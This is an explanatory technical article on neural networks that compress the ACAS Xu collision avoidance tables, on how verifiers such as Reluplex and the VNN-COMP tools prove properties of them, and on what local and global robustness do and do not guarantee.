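# Robustness and generalisation of neural networks in aircraft collision avoidance: what each property would guarantee

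## How a neural network comes to give collision avoidance advisories

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre when a collision threatens. It is the last layer of protection, after airspace design and air traffic control, and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which runs on hand-written rules. Its successor, the ACAS X family, replaces the rules with a large table of numbers computed in advance. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft and ACAS Xu is for unmanned ones.

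The ACAS Xu table is very large, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. A neural network here is a formula with many adjustable numbers, which training tunes until the formula's outputs are close to the table's. These networks have since become a standard test case for proving properties of neural networks. People commonly look for two properties in them, both distinct from keeping two aircraft apart: robustness, meaning that small changes in the input do not change the recommendation, and generalisation, meaning good behaviour on encounters outside the training data.

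### The encounter state and the five advisories

The ownship is the aircraft that carries the system, and the intruder is the other aircraft. Seven quantities make up the encounter state. The ranges below come from *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022), which took them from the training ranges of an early ACAS Xu prototype.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range in the prototype |
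|---|---|---|
| Range, ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| Bearing, θ | direction to the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −180° to 180° |
| Relative heading, ψ | the intruder's heading, measured from the ownship's | −180° to 180° |
| Ownship speed | | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | nine values from 0 to 100 s |
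| Previous advisory | what the system recommended a second ago | one of five |

The horizontal system cannot change either aircraft's altitude, so it represents the vertical situation with a single variable, τ. When τ is zero, the aircraft are level with each other, and only horizontal distance can keep them apart.

The system issues one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means no avoiding turn is necessary. "Weak left" and "weak right" mean a turn of 1.5 degrees per second, and "strong left" and "strong right" mean a turn of 3.0 degrees per second. All of these turns are gentle, since even a strong one takes 30 seconds to turn the aircraft 90 degrees.

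The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions (NMACs), generally defined as two aircraft coming within 100 ft of each other vertically and 500 ft horizontally. For the horizontal systems, an NMAC is a range below 500 ft when τ reaches zero. Analysts count NMACs rather than collisions so that a simulation can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one NMAC in ten is an actual collision.

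### From a decision problem to a table of scores

The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of decisions under uncertainty. The states *s* are the encounter states, and the actions *a* are the advisories. A transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s′ follows when the system issues advisory *a* in state *s*. A reward R(s, a) expresses what the designers want. An NMAC carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries smaller penalties, because pilots stop trusting a system that alerts too often.

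From these ingredients a computer calculates a score Q(s, a) for every advisory in every state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the rule. All scores start at zero, and the computer repeats this update:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over all possible next states s′, the maximum is over the advisories a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes the repeated calculation converge. In effect, the calculation works backwards from the collision. States in which the aircraft meet receive the penalty. In states one second earlier, each advisory receives the average penalty of the states it is likely to lead to, and the same step is repeated for earlier states. The best advisory in a state is the one with the highest score.

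The best available advisory may not prevent a collision. In a simplified vertical example, Katz and colleagues show a region just before impact where the optimal choice is to issue no advisory, because neither climbing nor descending would help by then and an alert would only add a penalty.

The computer calculates scores for a finite grid of states. In flight, the actual state falls between grid points, and the horizontal prototype uses the scores of the nearest one. Because sensors are imperfect, the system takes a weighted average of the scores for several possible states before it picks an advisory. A replacement for the table therefore has to reproduce the scores, not just the best-scoring advisory.

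### Why the table gave way to networks in research

The raw table for ACAS Xu takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers reduced it by a factor of 180 by dropping grid points where the scores change smoothly. The smaller table still has 120 million states with five scores each, and these 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that older certified avionics would need a representation under 120 MB. Newer hardware could hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

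*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues, 2016) proposed a single large network instead. It takes the seven quantities and passes them through six hidden layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. The output layer gives the five scores. The network's weights and constants, about 600,000 in total, take up 2.4 MB.

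Ordinary training, which minimises the average squared error of the scores, worked poorly. In many states the best and second-best advisories score almost the same, so a tiny error can swap them. The researchers therefore penalised the network more heavily for rating the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories in 72 to 74% of cases with ordinary training and in 90 to 94% with the asymmetric penalty.

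In 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.55 in 10,000 with the table and 1.27 in 10,000 with the network. The network can outperform the table it imitates because its scores vary continuously, whereas the table's jump from one grid point to the next. However, evaluating the network once took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to deal with 30 intruders within a second.

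In a 2018 paper, Julian and colleagues removed that computational burden by splitting the job among 45 small networks and running only one for any given state. In a new set of ten million simulated encounters, their first attempt had 1.85 NMACs per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. This was partly because a penalty made the table's scores jump sharply, and a small continuous function represents such jumps badly. The researchers then removed the penalty from the training data, applied it afterwards by formula, and adjusted the training target. The rate fell to 1.45, though the networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. The difference between 1.47 and 1.45 could be due to chance in ten million independent encounters, so the networks appear to have matched the table's NMAC rate.

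### The prototype and its relatives

Most later work examines a set of 45 networks that came from this line of research. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program for proving properties of neural networks, used them as its case study and describes them in detail. There is one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each takes the remaining five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and outputs five scores. Each network has 13,305 weights and constants, for a total of about 600,000, and the whole array takes up less than 3 MB. Unlike in the table described above, the lowest score marks the best advisory.

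Three other systems have similar names, but a proof about one system's networks does not carry over to another's. Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained and analysed ACAS sXu, the prototype for small drones, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. It has 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, and assumes a slower ownship. HorizontalCAS is an open-source imitation of early ACAS Xu by Julian and Kochenderfer. It has 40 networks and fixes both aircraft speeds, leaving only range, bearing and relative heading as inputs. VerticalCAS, by the same researchers, is the counterpart to ACAS Xa and recommends climbs and descents.

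### What flies today

The standardised systems use tables. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues at Stanford and MIT Lincoln Laboratory described the ACAS X logic as an optimised numeric table that manufacturers install and update as a file. They mentioned neural network compression only as a subject of recent research. ACAS Xa flew across the United States for nine months in an operational evaluation, and the European Union (2025) now accepts it on large aeroplanes as an alternative to the current version of TCAS. The ACAS Xu algorithm description in the standards catalogue GlobalSpec also refers to lookup tables. For small drones, Irfan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the table version had flown and that a flight of the network version was still only planned.

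According to an undated commentary from the International Federation of Airworthiness, modern implementations compress the table with deep neural networks, but the 2025 survey contradicts this. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) treats the networks as a proposal, as the survey does, but also states that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics at all. That is hard to reconcile with nine months of ACAS Xa flights. The paper's figures support a narrower claim, that the thinned ACAS Xu table, at more than 2 GB, does not fit in the 512 MB of memory on a recent flight management computer. The networks are research prototypes intended to solve this memory problem.

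### Two seconds of a head-on encounter

To see what the prototype does in use, suppose that two aircraft fly straight at each other at the same altitude, each at 600 ft/s, with 12,000 ft between them. They will meet in ten seconds. Suppose also, as Bak and Tran do, that the intruder holds its course, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

The previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ is zero, so the system runs the network for that pair of values. Suppose the network returns these scores, invented for illustration: clear of conflict 0.9, weak left 0.6, weak right 0.5, strong left 0.3, strong right 0.2. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, which is strong right.

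The ownship now turns right at 3 degrees per second for one second. In Julian and Kochenderfer's geometry, an aircraft with speed *v* and a turn rate of *u* radians per second moves forward by v · sin(u)/u and sideways by v · (1 − cos u)/u in that time. The ownship therefore moves 599.7 ft forward and 15.7 ft to the right, while the intruder covers 600 ft in the opposite direction. The ownship measures angles from its nose, which has turned three degrees, so the intruder's bearing and relative heading both shift by about three degrees.

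| Time | Range | Bearing (positive is left) | Relative heading | Previous advisory | New advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 12,000 ft | 0° | 180° | clear of conflict | strong right |
| 1 s | 10,800 ft | 3.1° | −177° | strong right | strong right |
| 2 s | 9,602 ft | 6.4° | −174° | strong right | … |

A different network runs in the second cycle because the previous advisory is now strong right. If this network also gives strong right the lowest score, the ownship is 63 ft off its original line after two seconds. Each advisory affects the next cycle by moving the aircraft and by determining which network runs.

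If the system holds the strong right turn, the same equations give a closest approach of about 1,550 ft. If it begins the turn with only six seconds left, the aircraft pass about 560 ft apart. With five seconds left, they pass about 390 ft apart, which is an NMAC. The advisory is a strong right in all three cases, but the outcome depends on when the turn starts and whether the system holds it.

### Decision boundaries and the operational design domain

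The scores for strong left and strong right are close together in the example because the table is nearly symmetric. Julian and colleagues found in 2016 that its scores nearly repeat when one mirrors the encounter and swaps left with right. An exact head-on encounter is its own mirror image, so with no turn in progress the left and right scores should almost tie. Such a state lies on or very near a decision boundary, the surface in the space of encounter states where the recommended advisory changes. On that surface two advisories share the best score, and a very small change in bearing can switch the advisory from right to left.

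Every system that gives more than one advisory has such boundaries, and crossing one is not necessarily dangerous. In the head-on case, either turn works equally well as long as the system does not alternate between them. The encounter state includes the previous advisory so that the system can stay consistent. The prototypes also have discontinuities that result from how they were built. For example, HorizontalCAS has networks for only eight values of τ and rounds the actual time down to the nearest one, so its scores can jump when the rounded value changes.

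The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which the network is specified to work. For the ACAS Xu prototype, the first table above gives the input ranges. When the intruder is more than 60,760 ft away, the system gives clear of conflict without using a network. The input ranges don't limit how sharply an intruder may turn or how late a pilot may react, so any claim about flight must specify such limits too. In HorizontalCAS, the intruder may turn at up to 1 degree per second. The domain is continuous, while the training data are points on a grid, so nearly every state an aircraft will meet lies between training points.

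### Three things a guarantee can be about

A guarantee can apply to a single run of the network, meaning that for every input in some region, the output obeys a rule. *Reluplex* includes the rule that the network must advise a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Robustness is a guarantee of this kind, under which the advisory stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given encounter state.

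The networks of Irfan and colleagues chose the same advisory as their table in 94.4% of the table's states, and a designer can keep a small table beside the network for the states where they disagree. Even a network that matched its table perfectly would repeat the table's own failures, including roughly 1.5 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) per 10,000 simulated encounters. Generalisation is how well the network performs on inputs that were not used in training, most obviously the states between the table's grid points.

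The remaining object is the closed loop of network and aircraft, in which each advisory changes the next encounter state. Closed-loop safety means that no permitted starting state leads to an NMAC when the aircraft follows the advisories. Proving this requires accounting for every state the two aircraft can reach.

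## How a verifier proves a rule about the network's advisories

A verifier either proves that a rule, or functional property, holds for every input in the region the rule covers, or it produces an input that breaks the rule. Simulated encounters can only sample that region, so they may miss a wrong advisory between the samples.

### From a rule to a search

*Reluplex* defines ten functional properties for the ACAS Xu prototype. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing, and it forbids the network to recommend clear of conflict. Its region has these limits:

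- The range is between 1,500 and 1,800 ft.
- The bearing is within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead.
- The relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (177.6° to 180°), so the intruder flies almost directly at the ownship.
- The ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more.

*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) writes the property as an implication, P ⇒ Q: if the input lies in the region (P), then at least one other advisory ranks above clear of conflict (Q).

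The verifier looks for a case where P is true and Q is false. It collects three groups of constraints: the limits of the region, the equations that connect each layer of the network to the next, and the negation of the rule. These networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score, so the negation of property 3 is that clear of conflict scores no higher than any of the other four advisories. If some set of numbers satisfies all the constraints, it contains a counterexample, an encounter state in which an intruder is directly ahead and the network recommends no turn. If none does, the property holds throughout the region.

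### Two cases for every neuron

Most of these constraints are linear, meaning that they only add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard linear programming software quickly decides whether thousands of linear constraints can hold at once. The ReLUs are the exception. Write *z* for the weighted sum that enters a neuron and *h* = max(0, *z*) for the value that leaves it. There are two cases:

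- The neuron is on: *z* ≥ 0 and *h* = *z*.
- The neuron is off: *z* ≤ 0 and *h* = 0.

Each case is linear, so once a verifier has chosen a case for every neuron, the network reduces to one linear formula plus a constant, which applies on a flat-sided piece of the input space. Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, build a verifier that moves from one piece to its neighbours and stops as soon as it finds an unsafe one.

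There are too many pieces to examine one at a time. A prototype network has 300 hidden neurons, each of which can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these do not occur for any input. Vincent and Schwager cite an estimate that the number that do occur is closer to the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For five inputs, that is 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion.

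Bound propagation lets the verifier rule out many cases at once. The verifier starts from the input ranges and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each *z* can take. A neuron is on throughout the region if its lowest value is positive, and off if its highest value is negative. Only the remaining neurons need a case split, in which the verifier examines the on case and the off case separately. Each split narrows the ranges further along the network, which often settles whether other neurons are on or off. In the *Reluplex* experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

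The Reluplex program also delays splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, and temporarily allows *z* and *h* to be inconsistent during the search. It then repairs the inconsistency, and splits on a neuron only after five repairs to that neuron's values.

### A network small enough to check by hand

An example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons. It gives each of two advisories a score and chooses the one with the lower score.

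- First neuron: z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₁ = max(0, z₁)
- Second neuron: z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ = max(0, z₂)
- Score of clear of conflict: h₁ + 0.5
- Score of strong right: h₂

The rule is that the network recommends strong right for every input. A counterexample would be an input for which h₁ + 0.5 ≤ h₂.

**Interval bounds.** The first neuron is always on because z₁ lies between 0 and 3. The second may be on or off because z₂ lies between −1 and 1. Clear of conflict therefore scores between 0.5 and 3.5, and strong right between 0 and 1. These ranges overlap, so the proof fails. The bounds allow clear of conflict to score 0.5 while strong right scores 1. No input produces both scores, because the first requires both inputs to be 0 and the second requires both to be 1. Interval bounds include this combination because they are calculated for each neuron separately, even though the neurons share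 their inputs.

**A case split.** If the second neuron is off, strong right scores 0 and clear of conflict scores at least 0.5, so the rule holds. If the second neuron is on, h₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the difference between the scores is

(2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = x₁ + 1.5.

This is at least 1.5, so the rule holds here too. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof. Two neurons have four combinations of on and off. The bounds ruled out two of these combinations, and the split checked the other two as separate cases.

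A tighter kind of bound makes even this split unnecessary. While z₂ runs from −1 to 1, the graph of max(0, z₂) never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints. Hence h₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2, which equals (x₁ + x₂)/2. The difference between the scores is then at least

(2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

which is never below 0.5. This is linear bound propagation. It carries formulas in the inputs from layer to layer instead of bare numbers, and so keeps track of what the neurons share. In a deep network the straight lines add slack at every layer and the bounds eventually become too loose. Current verifiers then split the problem, either on a neuron or by cutting the input region in two, and calculate the bounds again for each part. This combination is called branch and bound.

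### Soundness, completeness and the worst case

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. *Reluplex* proves that its method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The method is sound because no step loses a counterexample. If one exists, at least one branch of every split still contains it. The method is complete because splitting on every neuron leaves finitely many linear problems, each of which the simplex method can decide.

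*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes two verifiers that each lack one of these properties. SobolBox samples the network and searches near the extreme outputs. If it finds no violation, it may report that the property holds without having proved it. On the ACAS Xu networks it gave 157 answers out of a possible 186. All of them were right, but its method could still miss a counterexample. SuperSimple uses linear bounds and never splits, so it is incomplete. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties and left the other 85 undecided.

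Completeness says nothing about speed. *Reluplex* shows that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which a solution is easy to check but no known algorithm is fast in every case. Checking is easy here because one run of the network confirms a counterexample. To show that finding one can be hard, the researchers translate a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether one can set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes a clause:

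1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

Each clause gives 1 if any of its terms is true and 0 if none is, so the sum of *n* clauses is *n* only if all of them are true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not establish how hard a particular network of 300 neurons will be to verify.

### The ten properties and their first results

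The table gives all ten properties with the results from 2017. The times are totals over the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| No. | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant intruder, much slower than the ownship | Clear of conflict scores at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
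| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and closing | Not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 7.8 h |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 h |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 h |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 50 h |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
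| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | 11 h |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | proved | 28 h |
| 10 | Far-away intruder | Clear of conflict | 1 | proved | 5.5 h |

Property 7 has the largest region. It applies to the network used when the previous advisory was clear of conflict and τ is 100 seconds, and it covers every range up to 60,760 ft, every bearing, every relative heading and all permitted speeds. Property 8 also applies when τ is 100 seconds, but after a weak left advisory. It covers cases where the intruder is behind the ownship on the right, with a bearing between −180° and −135°, and flies within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of the ownship's heading. Both aircraft fly at 600 ft/s or more.

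The 166 answers took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex was a large advance at the time. It answered each of eight simpler questions about two of the networks in 93 seconds or less. With a limit of four hours per question, the general-purpose solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none of the eight, and the optimiser Gurobi answered three.

The counterexample to property 8 showed a real fault, because the network's output for that input did not match the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. They judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory they may rank the clear-of-conflict advisory last even when the intruder is far away.

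### The same questions in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools themselves on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition used the same ten properties, with the first four checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. This gave 186 cases, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, solved every case. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

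Ladner and colleagues number the questions without naming the property behind each one. The pattern of answers suggests that the numbers follow the order of the properties and networks. If so, property 6, which took Reluplex 50 hours in 2017, took Vibecheck 8.4 seconds. Property 3 took Reluplex an average of 11 minutes per network and PyRAT at most 3.3 seconds. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since the newer tools ran on graphics processors.

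On the same reading, the 2026 answers change the picture in four places:

- Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex ran out of time.
- Property 7 is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, so there is a state with 100 seconds left before the aircraft are level in which the network advises a strong turn.
- Properties 3 and 4 fail on three networks each. These are the networks for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds, which the 2017 study had left out.
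- One of the 35 networks that Reluplex reported as violating property 2 in fact satisfies it.

The failures on property 3 are probably correct behaviour. The two aircraft will pass each other within a second and will not be at the same altitude for at least a minute, so no turn is necessary. The competition applied the rule more widely than the rule's designers intended. The reversal on property 2 may be due to rounding. Reluplex ran in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and its designers warned that their checks on accumulated error did not guarantee soundness.

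A reported counterexample is more trustworthy than a reported proof, because the organisers run the network on every counterexample but have no such check for proofs. Requiring tools to output proofs that another program can check remains a long-term goal. Across the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did so once. Agate did so 955 times, and its developer blames a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck had no such errors, although its makers produced it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. Three complete tools agree on the ACAS Xu properties, which is good evidence that their answers are right.

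Verifiers are not this fast on all networks. The best tool answered 38 of 60 questions about much larger image classifiers, a set chosen to include difficult questions.

### What a proved rule leaves open

A proof covers only the stated region. The region of property 3 includes 0.5% of the permitted values for range, 1.9% for bearing, 0.7% for relative heading and 20% for each speed. Multiplied together, these come to about one part in 40 million of a network's input space. The region is also lopsided, because it includes an intruder with a relative heading of 178° but not its mirror image at −178°.

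The proof also covers only the rule as written. Leino and colleagues point out that many such specifications forbid an output without defining the correct one. Property 3 permits any turn, weak or strong, in either direction, so a network could alternate between left and right every second and still satisfy it.

The rule also doesn't cover whether the advisory helps. In the region of property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they pass within 0.93 seconds. In that time a strong turn moves the ownship about 22 ft sideways. The initial offset is at most about 110 ft, so if the aircraft are level, they will pass well within 500 ft of each other whatever the network advises. Property 5 is an even clearer case, because it requires strong right when τ is zero and the intruder is between 250 and 400 ft away, which already counts as an NMAC. Both properties are useful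 checks that the network gives sensible outputs close to a collision. Showing that the aircraft never get that close requires analysing the closed loop.

The same verifiers can answer questions about local robustness, with a small box around one encounter state as the region.

### From the verified model to the flying system

A verifier treats a network as a formula in real numbers, but an aircraft would run the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the number of digits, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

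In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove that a verifier that is sound for a network's real-number formula can be unsound for the program that runs. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because it would still be analysing the formula. They built networks with hidden switches that respond to the precision or order of the arithmetic, so that each network behaves well as a formula but misbehaves on the target machine. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

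This attack requires tampering with the network and knowing the target machine well. In a network without such a switch, rounding should matter only where two scores nearly tie. A developer can guard against rounding errors by proving the rule with a margin, for example that clear of conflict loses by more than the largest possible rounding error. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, because its rounding error has a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs of robustness.

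Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs slightly outside the stated region, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the rule only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still earns its points, but the result does not count against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another implementation.

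A larger gap arises from the code around the network, which allows for sensor error by averaging the scores over several possible encounter states. A rule can hold in each of those states and fail for the average. In this invented example, two states are equally likely and the weak turns score too high to matter:

| | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Strong right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 1 | 2 | 9 |
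| State B | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, which is a turn in both state A and state B, as property 3 requires. The system nevertheless issues clear of conflict, because that advisory has the lowest average score. This could happen when an intruder is straight ahead, since a small error in bearing can change the better turn from left to right. Rules that require one particular advisory do not have this weakness, because if strong right, for example, has the lowest score in every possible state, it also has the lowest average.

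## What robustness promises and how far the networks have it

Robustness requires only that a collision avoidance network give the same advisory in nearby encounter states. The network's own advisory in one state can therefore serve as the standard for the states around it, whereas most other rules depend on someone deciding in advance which advisory is right. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that robustness is worth studying because correct specifications are hard to write and smooth behaviour is desirable in any network.

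Concern about robustness came from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice in a picture can make a network name a different object. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. In a collision avoidance network, the equivalent would be a change of a few feet in range that switches the advisory from "strong right" to "clear of conflict".

### Robust advisories and robust scores

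Write N(x) for the advisory that the network gives in encounter state x. The network is locally robust at a state x₀, for a distance δ, if

N(x) = N(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ.

The bars stand for distance, which *Reluplex* measures as the largest change in any one input. The states within δ of x₀ therefore form a box, and all five inputs may shift by the full δ at once. Feet and degrees are not comparable, so each input is normalised by dividing it by the width of its permitted range. The previous advisory and τ stay fixed.

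A second definition concerns the scores. Write C(x, a) for the score of advisory *a* in state x. The scores are robust at x₀, for a distance δ and a tolerance ε, if

|C(x, a) − C(x₀, a)| < ε for every advisory a and every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ.

This allows the advisory to change, but only when the top scores at x₀ are close. If the best advisory leads the runner-up by at least 2ε at x₀, it stays the best throughout the box, because each score moves by less than ε. If the lead is smaller, another advisory may become the best, but only one whose score at x₀ was within 2ε of the best.

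Global robustness has no central state. It requires that whenever two states x₁ and x₂ in a region are within δ of each other, every score differs by less than ε between them. To check this, a verifier needs a copy of the network for each state, which doubles the number of neurons. The region is also large, so fewer neurons are always on or always off across it. In 2017 the Reluplex program could prove local robustness for networks of several hundred neurons, but global robustness only for networks of a few dozen. Wang, Huang and Zhu later developed a more efficient way to encode the two copies together in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*.

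Most research papers, like the definitions above, call a network "robust" if its output stays nearly constant, whether or not that output is correct. In 2026 the software company MathWorks re-analysed the ACAS Xu prototype in a series of worked examples. One of them, *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, calls a network with nearly constant output "stable" and uses "robust" only if the network is also correct.

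### How large a small change can be

The tests in *Reluplex* use distances from 0.01 to 0.1. Since the networks take normalised inputs, these are most naturally fractions of each input's range. MathWorks uses the same ranges as Bak and Tran, and they give these conversions:

| Distance δ | Range | Bearing and relative heading | Ownship speed | Intruder speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6,076 ft | 36° | 110 ft/s | 120 ft/s |
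| 0.05 | 3,038 ft | 18° | 55 ft/s | 60 ft/s |
| 0.025 | 1,519 ft | 9° | 27.5 ft/s | 30 ft/s |
| 0.01 | 608 ft | 3.6° | 11 ft/s | 12 ft/s |

Each change may go in either direction, so a box with δ = 0.1 is more than 12,000 ft long and 72° wide. In the head-on encounter described earlier, where the aircraft close at 1,200 ft/s, a range of 6,076 ft is about five seconds of flight. A one-second delay there made the difference between a miss and an NMAC, and the 1,200 ft covered in that second is a normalised distance of only 0.02. Even the smallest distance in the table exceeds the 500 ft that separates a near miss from an NMAC.

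### Why no useful network is robust everywhere

A network that gives clear of conflict in every state, always with the same five scores, is locally robust at every state for any δ and globally robust for any ε, but it would never prevent a collision. Such a network is correct when τ is 101 seconds, because the ACAS sXu table gives clear of conflict everywhere at that value. Irfan and colleagues left the five networks for that value out of their robustness analysis because a constant could replace them.

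A network that gives more than one advisory can't be robust everywhere. Suppose it gives clear of conflict in state *a* and strong right in state *b*. The permitted inputs form a box, so the straight line from *a* to *b* stays inside it. We can mark points along this line, from *a* to *b*, no more than δ apart. If the network were robust at all of them, each point would have the same advisory as the next, so *a* and *b* would share one. They do not, so robustness fails at one or more of these points. For δ = 0.01, a hundred steps connect any two states. A smaller δ needs more steps, but always a finite number. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, conclude from this argument that only a network with a single output for all inputs is robust everywhere.

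Robustness fails at every state within δ of a decision boundary, so the failures form a band on either side of it. For a flat boundary perpendicular to one input axis and well inside the domain, the band contains 20% of all states at δ = 0.1 and 2% at δ = 0.01. A low share of robust states may therefore reflect only a large δ or many boundaries.

Robustness would be a fault at some states. An exact head-on encounter with no turn in progress lies on or near the boundary between left and right turns, so a faithful network should advise a right turn in some states of the box around it and a left turn in others. A network that advised a right turn throughout the box would be robust there but wrong in part of it. Robustness at x₀ guarantees that the advisory is constant throughout the box, but that advisory is correct throughout only if it is correct at x₀ and the correct advisory does not change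 inside the box.

The boundary argument does not apply to score robustness, because two advisories can swap ranks while their scores barely change. A ReLU network's scores vary continuously over a bounded domain, so for any ε there is some δ at which the scores are robust everywhere. The difficulty is proving this for useful values of ε and δ. The constant network also satisfies score robustness.

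### Tests around single encounter states

*Reluplex* tested one of the 45 prototype networks at five arbitrary encounter states and five distances. At three of the states, the network was robust for every distance up to 0.1. At the other two, it was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. Larger distances took far longer to verify. For one state, the proof took six seconds at 0.01 and four hours at 0.1.

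These five results are weak evidence about the rest of the network. If the five states had been a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 15% and 95%. Five boxes with δ = 0.1 also cover at most 0.16% of the input space, and covering all of it with boxes of δ = 0.01 would take more than 300 million boxes for each network. The competition that Ladner and colleagues ran in 2026 does not add to these results, because all its ACAS Xu questions concern the ten functional properties.

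In their 2017 follow-up, Katz and colleagues tested the scores at five arbitrary states of one network, with δ fixed at 0.018, or about 1,100 ft of range and 6.5° of bearing. Every score stayed within 0.01 of its central value at three states, within 0.02 at four, and within 0.03 at all five. The slowest of these proofs took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five. The researchers preferred this kind of robustness because it also makes sense near a decision boundary. They left open how to choose the states, δ and ε.

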